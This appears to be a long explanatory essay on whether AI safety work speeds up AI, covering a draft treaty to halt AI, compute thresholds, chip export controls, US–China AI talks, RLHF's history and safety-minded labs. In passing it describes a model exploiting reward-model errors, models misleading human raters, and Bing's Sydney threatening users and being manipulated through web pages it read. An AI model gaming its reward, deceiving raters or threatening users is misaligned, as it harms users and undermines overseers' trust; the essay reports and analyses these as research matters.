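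The argument that safety work is acceleration works only if "world government" means the same thing in every step. If it means a sovereign with authority over everything, many people do reject it, but step 2 is open to doubt because the draft treaty is a possible way to halt AI without one. If it means any body that can enforce a global rule on one technology, step 2 is much more plausible. But step 3, that the policy does without a world government, is then false of the treaty, because its supporters want such a body. In either case, the treaty's supporters haven't accepted uncontained AI.

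The draft's critics still have a serious complaint about freedom. Someone who opposes world government because distant officials might decide what scientists may study has much the same reason to oppose this coalition. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the new powers. They think the present course is worse, because if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, fewer than a dozen people might control it.

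### What nuclear inspectors achieved

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious test of what states can do without a world government. It took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons, and the others promised not to acquire any and got help with civilian nuclear power in return. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities. Scher and colleagues say the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been.

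India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea signed it but later left. India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, only four years after the treaty took effect.

Four escapes from the nuclear treaty in more than half a century is a respectable record, because a new nuclear state is dangerous but hasn't yet led to a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues think even one escape would be too many for AI, and consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, an AI treaty that worked as well as the nuclear one would fail. It might still delay the failure by years or decades, and acceleration in the strict sense depends on such delays.

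AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons for other reasons. Companies as well as governments would be tempted to cheat, because a more capable model could earn a great deal of money, unlike a bomb. A thief can copy a trained model as easily as any other file, which is impossible with enriched uranium. And the two leaders in AI would have to stop advancing under the treaty, whereas the nuclear treaty let the leading powers keep the weapons they had.

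A few differences would make the AI inspectors' job easier. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, so officials could track the chips from the factory. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and a cluster that large uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide.

Nuclear inspectors also benefit from a physical limit. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, and no design will make it work with a thousandth of that, so inspectors can look for much the same quantities decade after decade. The computing needed for advanced AI has no such fixed minimum, at least within the range that matters here.

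### How a fixed threshold wears away

Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. If algorithms improve by a factor g each year, a training run of C operations performed n years from now will do as well as a run of

C × gⁿ

operations would today. With g = 3, a run of 10²⁴ operations in five years' time would match one of 243 × 10²⁴ today, although the number in the treaty hadn't changed.

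The rate is uncertain, so the table also includes rates of 2 and 5. The middle column shows how many years it would take before a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, can produce what takes 10²⁴ today. The last column shows how many years it would take before a run at the 10²⁴ limit could produce dangerous AI, assuming purely for illustration that this would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods.

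| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until an unmonitored run matches today's 10²⁴ | Years until a run at the limit matches today's 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 5 times | 2.9 | 4.3 |

So a fixed limit would last between four and ten years in this example. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

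The agency could lower the limits to keep up, but then the inspectors would have more work. To give the same protection as now, the largest uninspected cluster would have to shrink to a third of its size each year. Starting from 16 chips, it would reach a single chip after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that, if the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

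This is why they want to restrict research. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from 3 times to 1.1 times, the 10²⁴ limit in the example would last about 72 years instead of about six. On its own, a cap on large training runs would also slow research somewhat, because researchers could no longer test ideas at the largest scale, but probably not by that much. The treaty's long-term success therefore depends mostly on the research restrictions, which are its most intrusive part.

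Dangerous AI may require some minimum amount of computing, but that minimum could be below the draft's limits. Suppose the human brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, a guess from the middle of a very wide range. Thirty years is roughly 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain would perform about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty, the same number at which the ban starts. If engineers found learning methods as efficient as the brain's, they could train something like a human mind without breaking that limit.

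These sums support a middle position, that states can halt AI without a world government while training needs large, visible clusters, but may lose that ability once it doesn't. Scher and colleagues come close to saying this, since they think their agreement would probably work if states adopted it soon, and that delay could undermine it. Vitalik Buterin's idea of a temporary pause on AI hardware also relies on clusters being visible. On this view, Step 2 is false now but might become true later, and how much later would depend on whether states slowed research in the meantime.

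The draft also assumes that the halt comes before AI systems can do much AI research themselves. After that, a small number of legal chips running an existing model could do the research the treaty forbids. Inspectors would then have to watch how people use models as well as how they train them, which would bring the treaty much closer to the surveillance its opponents predict.

### Could a halt speed anything up?

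A treaty that worked would delay dangerous AI, which counts as a gain in the formula S − rt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, they estimate that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If each pause delayed dangerous AI by that long, then at the earlier example's rate of 100 units of safety work a year, the American pause would add 50 units and the joint one about 200.

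But the treaty itself might interfere with safety research during the halt. Some methods advance both alignment and capability, so the officials who draw up the list of approved methods would have to decide whether to treat each one as alignment work or as a step towards superintelligence. They would have to deal in practice with the claim that safety work can't avoid capability side effects.

Trying to get a treaty could also speed AI up. Developers who expected a ban on large training runs would have a reason to finish as many as they could first, especially since people could keep using existing models. Governments that came to see superintelligence as decisive for their security might start secret projects, which Scher and colleagues list as a reason not to wait. And if the treaty collapsed after some years, the overhang could set off a rush. So a failed campaign might speed AI up, even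 though a successful one would slow it down. Nobody has estimated how large these effects would be. They differ from the side effect in step 5 because they come from the prospect of restraint and don't make AI any more useful.

### What chip export controls have done

A single government can restrict access to AI chips without a treaty, as the United States already does through export controls. But those controls are meant to keep China behind, and they don't limit AI in the United States.

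In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called second-tier. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them, though he gave no number, while China tried to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that President Trump has suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

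Chinese companies got around the controls by renting chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November the Commerce Department responded with a rule requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry objected strongly and threatened countermeasures.

This looks like a small version of the spread of surveillance that opponents of a pause predict. Officials began by controlling who buys chips, and now have to deal with who uses them remotely. But so far they have responded by licensing shipments to five more countries, which is much less intrusive than monitoring people's home computers. Export controls work at the point of sale, so they need no inspectors in laboratories, but they also reveal little about what happens to a chip afterwards, which anyone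 enforcing the treaty would need to know.

The controls have a doubtful record of keeping China behind in AI itself. Bessent says Chinese chips are many years behind, while Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese AI company was about six months behind. If both are right, a long lead in chips has given American developers a much shorter lead in models. Both figures are rough guesses, and Bessent has a political interest in showing that the controls work. Rented chips and better algorithms could explain part of the gap between the two leads.

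Export controls could also make a later halt harder. The draft treaty relies on the small number of companies that make advanced chips, and the controls give China a reason to build a separate supply. After the November summit, Trump said that China would make its own chips if the United States didn't sell them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A policy that slows Chinese AI for a few years might therefore leave inspectors with two supply chains to track, one of them outside American control.

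### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI risks, though on a much smaller scale than MIRI's team proposes. On 20 September 2026, Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

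Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to the alert channel later that week. They also agreed to regular talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed both the channel and the talks (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

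Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that setting up an alert channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

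Bessent had described a slightly wider plan in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

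The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Trump, who had been reluctant in September to add any guardrails, told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super", but he gave no details. At the Shenzhen summit he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

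Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The alert channel could be an early measure of this kind. Neither government has announced anything that would limit how much computing a developer may use, require chips to be registered, or restrict research. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

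The US and Chinese presidents are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs. Neither has asked for a halt, which is the main obstacle to a treaty at present. It would be at least as great an obstacle to a world government, since both countries would have to agree to that too, and would give up far more by doing so.

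## Training with human feedback: a safety method that made chatbots useful

Unless governments halt AI development, most technical safety work happens alongside it, often inside the companies that build the models. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers who worried about uncontrollable AI developed it to teach systems goals that nobody could write down exactly. It then helped turn language models, which had only continued text, into assistants people wanted to use. If safety work brings dangerous AI forward, as step 5 of the argument claims, the effect should be easiest to find with RLHF.

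### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. After this training, it writes fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. If someone types in a question, it may continue with more questions, because questions often come in lists on the web.

Developers usually begin by paying people to write good answers to sample requests, then train the model to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, already produces a passable assistant. Next, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Picking an answer is quicker than writing one, and people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have written.

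Nobody could judge every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It gives each answer y to a request x a score r(x, y). The further apart two scores are, the more confidently it predicts which answer a person would pick:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the person picked y₁ and rejected y₂, the loss for that comparison is

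−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss over all comparisons as small as possible.

In an invented example, someone asks why the sky is blue, and the reward model scores a clear answer 1.2 and a rambling one 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a predicted chance of σ(0.8), or about 0.69, that a person picks the clear answer. If the person picks it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person picks the rambling answer, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training pushes the scores toward each other more than twice as strongly.

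In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximises the average value of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, π₀(y | x) is the same probability before this step began, and β sets how heavily the model is penalized for moving away from its starting point. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

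Without that penalty, the model would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has become four times as likely as before to give the clear answer about the sky. The penalty is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which reduces the answer's score from 1.2 to 1.06. Now suppose a piece of flattering nonsense scores 2.0, but the model would have to become 100,000 times as likely as before to write it. The penalty would be 1.15, reducing the score to 0.85, so the clear answer would still score higher.

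The penalty can't correct the raters' errors. If raters reward a confidently stated mistake because they don't notice it, the reward model will learn to reward such mistakes too.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose which showed better behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, less than an hour's work. Safety was part of the researchers' motive, because a goal such as a good backflip is hard to write as a formula, and a system that pursues a badly specified goal can do harm.

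Christiano (2023) gives his own reasons in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge a system's actions by their expected consequences and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble eventually, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too fast for anyone to stop. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to weren't interested in these deeper problems because they thought learning from expensive human judgments was impractical. He hoped a working version would get people to study these problems.

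An early attempt to use RLHF on language models in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, later built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving moved to DeepMind. By the time Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, some of the team's members were applying the method to products.

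That work led to InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, mostly to requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. They then trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and asked people to compare the models' answers with those of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. People preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the full GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT about 85 per cent of the time.

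On several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though, RLHF made the models slightly worse until Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of the original text prediction back into the training. So the method mostly made existing abilities easier to use. Any large effect on when dangerous AI arrives, which is acceleration in the strict sense, would therefore have to come through money, attention and competition.

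OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to *What just happened?*, a history of alignment research by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, much of the chatbot's code came from WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Some researchers had joined that project for safety reasons, because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its analysts could not recall an internet application growing faster.

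Developers have since changed most parts of the method. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, a model does much of the comparing itself, following a written list of principles. Direct preference optimisation, from 2023, does away with the separate reward model. Its inventors noticed that the best possible model under the objective above satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

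The last term is the same for both answers to a request, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the loss and train the model directly on the comparisons.

For mathematics and programming, many developers now also use rewards from automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. This training is much more openly meant to improve capability than RLHF is, and it can reuse algorithms and software built for RLHF. People hardly considered that side effect of RLHF in the 2023 debate.

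### Alignment as a commercial input

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and users quickly taught it to post racial slurs. Nielsen thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still mention AI only on their inside pages. He also compares alignment techniques to the devices that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Such devices make the bombs worth building, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

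Dependable behaviour pleases customers and governments, lets other companies build on a model, and reassures investors. Two years later, Nielsen used RLHF as his main example. He argued that it was crucial to ChatGPT's launch and so helped start a furious race towards superintelligence.

The InstructGPT study supports the claim that the method was good business. Training the largest model with RLHF took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models. A company with no interest in preventing catastrophe would also have had reason to pay for that improvement. The method also works for quite different ideas of good behaviour. Nielsen points out that Elon Musk's Grok uses RLHF but is tuned differently from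 its rivals, perhaps to attract users who consider themselves edgier.

But the same facts make it harder to blame safety researchers for the acceleration. Nielsen says Tay's failure gave companies an incentive to develop techniques like RLHF. If so, they would probably have developed something similar before long even if no one had worried about superintelligence, and the safety researchers only made it happen a little earlier.

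Nielsen says he is torn over what he calls an "alignment dilemma", and he doesn't conclude that people should stop such work. Practical work on real systems may be the only way to learn how to make safe ones, and researchers learn faster from it than from abstract argument. But it may also hasten a bad outcome while only very slightly improving the chance of a good one.

### Christiano's defence

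Christiano makes three main claims about the size of the acceleration. He argues that others would have developed RLHF as it became more commercially important. He also thinks simpler methods would have worked nearly as well, especially training a model to imitate good conversations. Finally, he expects the side effects of safety research to be a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are few, aren't trying to speed things up, and work in a field where each extra person adds less.

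His wild guess is that he may have been among the hundred people who most accelerated AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disputed this in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. Christiano at first found the $10 billion unreasonable, but Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. The extra $10 billion was 2–5 per cent of that total, and Christiano was probably happy to agree with that.

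They still disagreed about how much time it represented. Christiano guessed that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly towards general AI than most spending does, and because the release drew Google and Microsoft into a race. Their estimates were closer than the tone of the argument suggests.

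### The feedback or the chat window?

ChatGPT ran on a stronger model than GPT-3, was free, and let anyone talk to it in a web page, whereas GPT-3 was mainly a tool for developers. OpenAI had made instruction-following models the default for developers in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, without causing a public sensation. This suggests that easy access mattered a great deal, though it doesn't show that people would have enjoyed using a badly behaved model.

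A better test compares RLHF with the next best method. People in the debate compared two OpenAI models from 2022. The earlier one was trained to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and the later one was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano cited head-to-head comparisons that showed a real but modest difference, but one commenter had found the earlier model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. The two models may also have differed in their other training data. Imitating highly rated answers still depended on human ratings, so that method came out of much the same line of work as RLHF. Human feedback as a whole may therefore have added a lot even if reinforcement learning added little.

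*What just happened?* cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano and says that the large model that lost to the small one had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The second claim seems to be mistaken. The headline comparison was with GPT-3 trained only on text prediction, and the fine-tuned version was a separate model used as a common reference. So the result shows that fine-tuning and RLHF together beat size alone, but not how much RLHF contributed. Ouyang and colleagues did find that RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning at the same size, though by less than it improved on plain GPT-3.

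The other piece of evidence is Sydney, the persona of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It insulted and threatened some users. Habryka cited it as a chatbot without RLHF and called it economically unviable, but he relied on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Commenters replied that the training may have been poor, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF didn't, and that users could manipulate it through the web pages it read. Sydney is weak evidence that imitation alone wasn't good enough for a public product, and it gives little indication of how long a better attempt would have taken.

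### Would someone else have done it?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway. It argues that a market finds every profitable idea quickly only if many informed people are looking, and that before ChatGPT the few researchers at the cutting edge felt little commercial pressure. The post's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets better answers by making a model write out its reasoning. For a few years, according to the post, hardly anyone knew of the technique outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Once it became public, companies trained models to use it.

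Habryka objected more specifically that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF operation was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano credited John Schulman's team with building ChatGPT and was sure Schulman would have made something as good. Habryka argued that even Schulman had been partly motivated by safety, though Christiano thought he mainly wanted to make useful things. *What just happened?* generalises the objection: if one safety researcher declined the work, the people most likely to do it were other safety researchers, who were also telling themselves that someone else would do it if they didn't.

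Suppose five teams of safety researchers are working on a method, and each would finish within a month of the others. If one team gives up, the method arrives at most a month later, but if all five give up, it arrives two years later, when a commercial team develops it. Each team can truthfully say that it accelerated the method by no more than a month, although together they accelerated it by two years. Christiano's estimate of a few days applies to one person, so it doesn't settle how large an effect the safety community had as a whole.

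### Do small head starts grow?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also claims that a small early gain can bring catastrophe much closer because progress compounds, and illustrates this with an exponential curve. Commenters pointed out that the "small" gain on the graph equals a third to a half of the remaining time, and that an exponential curve doesn't support the claim.

If capability C grows at a constant rate k, then C = C₀eᵏᵗ. An improvement that multiplies capability by m brings every later level forward by log(m)/k, no matter when it comes. One commenter suggested that compounding might matter if growth is faster than exponential, which could happen if AI speeds up AI research. A simple model of such growth is dC/dt = kC², where capability becomes unlimited after time 1/(kC). Multiplying C by m then divides the remaining time by m, so an early improvement saves more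 time than a late one.

The table shows how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive with a hypothetical improvement of 10 per cent. In the first row, capability doubles every year. In the second, it follows the faster curve, with 20 years left.

| Growth of capability | If nobody else ever finds the improvement | If others find it a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 7 weeks | No lasting change |
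| Ever faster | 22 months | About a month |

Compounding can turn a small gain into a large one, but mainly if nobody else would have made the same discovery. Once others catch up, most or all of the head start disappears. The calculation leaves out the investors and competitors that a visible success attracts, who remain after rivals catch up. In ChatGPT's case, they probably account for most of the effect.

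### The argument from overhangs

Christiano also argues that avoiding RLHF would have gained less time than it seems. People would have underestimated language models for longer, then rushed to catch up when they discovered their mistake. He says slower spending now leaves room for a faster increase later. He would prefer that training a transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, presumably because a project that already costs so much is harder to scale up suddenly.

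*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that using up an overhang is just another name for advancing capability. That is true, but it doesn't quite answer Christiano, who accepts this downside and claims a benefit to weigh against it. A commenter on the post gives a more useful test. Using up an overhang is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly do it anyway, and if doing it early doesn't attract money or produce ideas that speed up later advances. ChatGPT plainly fails the second condition.

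*What just happened?* adds that safety researchers have used overhangs to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. The last limit they expected was the supply of chips, and the AI boom has since drawn enormous investment into chip production. This suggests that people should say what would still limit progress before they use an overhang to excuse acceleration. It doesn't refute the idea of an overhang, which any pause has to take into account.

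### Counting the weeks

The net-gain formula S − rt takes the safety work that a project adds, S, and subtracts the work that others lose because dangerous AI comes t years sooner. At the earlier example's rate of r = 100 units a year, Christiano's estimate of a few days means a loss of about one unit. His estimate for the whole ChatGPT release means a loss of 2 to 8 units, and Habryka's means 15 to 31, at least half of which he would attribute to RLHF. If these guesses are roughly right, RLHF didn't have to add much safety work to be worthwhile, compared with the 40 units that the project in the earlier example added.

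The harm also depends on which weeks are lost. Christiano argues that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week wasn't very harmful, because few people were doing anything about AI risk in 2018. His argument holds if safety research grows in response to capability. An earlier ChatGPT then also means earlier safety research, and the lost week comes from before the awakening, when little of that research was being done. If safety research instead grows with time, whatever AI can do, as students graduate and institutions slowly form, the lost week comes from the end of the time available. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen near the end, so losing those weeks would do the most harm.

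Nobody has measured t, though people have at least argued about how many weeks it is, and nobody has even guessed at S. Christiano says that RLHF gave researchers a basic solution whose failures they could study, including realistic cases of models misleading the people who rate them. It also supplied parts for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Critics reply that RLHF hides problems by making models look better behaved, though researchers can still train models without it for comparison.

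In the comments, Christiano gave the argument against the value of his work that he found most compelling. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. Most of the research that built on RLHF therefore had to wait for larger models, and safety researchers could have worked on something else until other people developed RLHF for their own reasons. That would make S smaller, since much of the benefit of starting early was expected to come from this later research.

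Researchers could have had some of that benefit without ChatGPT. The RLHF research of 2017 to 2020 needed test models and paid raters, but not a free public chatbot. Christiano also separates the research from the release, and allows that releasing ChatGPT may have been a really destructive decision by OpenAI. Yet the team had published its methods, and any company with a large language model could have turned them into a product. Keeping the methods secret would have made that harder, but it would also have kept them from safety researchers elsewhere.

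## DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic: companies shaped by worry about AI

The researchers who developed human-feedback training worked for companies created with the help of people who worried about AI. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had founders or early funders who thought advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and each now competes to build the most capable systems. A company can speed up AI much more than a single training method can, because it also raises money, hires researchers and pushes rivals to move faster.

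### Three companies, each wary of the last

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. A year later Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. The investor Peter Thiel made the first large investment after Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and now funds research on AI risk, bought a stake of about 1 per cent. Google bought the company in 2014. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and many observers credit that match with turning the Chinese government's attention to AI.

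Sam Altman and Elon Musk didn't trust Google with AI. Early in 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he emailed Musk that people could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, with pledges of $1 billion from themselves, Thiel and others. In 2017 it received a further $30 million on the advice of Holden Karnofsky, who at the time ran a foundation that pays for much of the world's AI safety work. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a race that would leave no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing and start helping if another careful project came close to building human-level AI first.

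Critics mostly blame OpenAI's work on language models for speeding up the field. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and eight colleagues at OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources that go into training it. One of these laws was roughly

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computing used to train it and C₀ is a constant. Every tenfold increase in computing cut the error by about 11 per cent. Researchers already knew that bigger models tended to be better, but now anyone with a budget could estimate in advance how much better. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, its model from 2019.

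Amodei led the team that built both models. He and several colleagues then fell out with Altman over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and the commercial release of GPT-3, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Four of the ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper helped found it. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, quotes one founder as saying that the scaling laws put them "on a clock", because competing would cost more every year. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were the first to invest. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX then invested $500 million, and Amazon eventually invested $8 billion.

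In March 2023 Anthropic published a statement of its views on safety, saying that it generally kept its work on capabilities to itself because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic put Claude on sale in the same month as the statement, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

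### Why careful people might want to lead

Altman's email contains half of a strategy that all three companies have followed in some form. The strongest version starts from the claim that dangerous AI is coming whether or not careful people build it, because much of the knowledge is public and the rewards are enormous. If careful people stay out, someone less careful will build the first dangerous system. If they stay at the front, they can study the newest systems instead of guessing about them from older ones. They also gain a lead, which gives them time for precautions when it matters most. Their rivals may copy those precautions, either from embarrassment or because governments make them law.

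This depends on two premises. The inevitability premise is that the field would have moved almost as fast without the careful company. The influence premise is that the company's presence makes whoever builds dangerous AI behave more safely.

A short formula shows how the two fit together. Suppose the company's existence raises the chance that a careful developer gets there first by q. The chance of catastrophe is p₁ if a careless developer is first and p₂ if a careful one is. The company also brings dangerous AI forward by t years, and each lost year adds c to the chance of catastrophe. The company then lowers the chance of catastrophe by

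q(p₁ − p₂) − ct.

In an invented example, q is 20 per cent, a careless developer has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 20 per cent chance. The first term is then 4 percentage points. If each lost year adds 2 points, founding the company is worthwhile unless it brings dangerous AI forward by more than two years. But if competition forces the careful developer to cut corners until its chance of causing a catastrophe is 35 per cent, the first term falls to 1 point and the limit falls to six months. The formula leaves out any effect on careless rivals, who might become a little safer by copying the careful developer.

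The premises are in tension. If competition is so fierce that staying out would slow nobody down, a careful company will also lose ground with every precaution that delays it. The strategy still makes sense if most of the useful precautions cause little delay, or if the company builds a lead big enough to absorb the longer delays.

### The charge of moderate accelerationism

Some critics within the safety community say that Amodei and his colleagues acted as moderate accelerationists, repeatedly choosing the faster course and justifying it with safety arguments that turned out to be flawed.

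The critics' main evidence is GPT-3. According to Hao, Amodei argued after GPT-2 that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have a lead it could use to work on safety. He also wanted larger models for safety research, because he hoped to train them with human feedback and GPT-1 was too weak for that. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei wanted to train a single model on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when doctoral students at the best American universities considered ten chips a luxury.

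Keeping such a lead requires secrecy, but the team described its methods in papers, and in June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers, apparently sooner than Amodei had intended. Hao reports that the head of Google's research division then urged his staff to pool their computing power for one giant model. DeepMind put more resources into language models, and researchers at Meta asked their managers to do the same. Most of those companies' executives held back until ChatGPT came out in 2022.

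The critics' second complaint is that Anthropic later competed. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a summary of Anthropic's pitch to investors, which described plans to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any that then existed. Later that year Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, before its main rivals did. The critics conceded in 2025 that none of these releases went far beyond what other companies could do, and that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI.

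Critics also accuse Anthropic of weakening regulation. California's SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care that future models didn't cause critical harm. Anthropic opposed the original text, chiefly because it let the state sue a company before any harm had happened, and argued that nobody yet knew what good practice was. It gave the bill guarded support after amendments, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic's opposition counts against the influence premise, since we would expect a company that hopes governments will adopt its precautions to welcome a law enforcing them. Anthropic replied that a premature rule could lock in bad practices. That worry is reasonable in a young field, but it also suits a company the law would have regulated.

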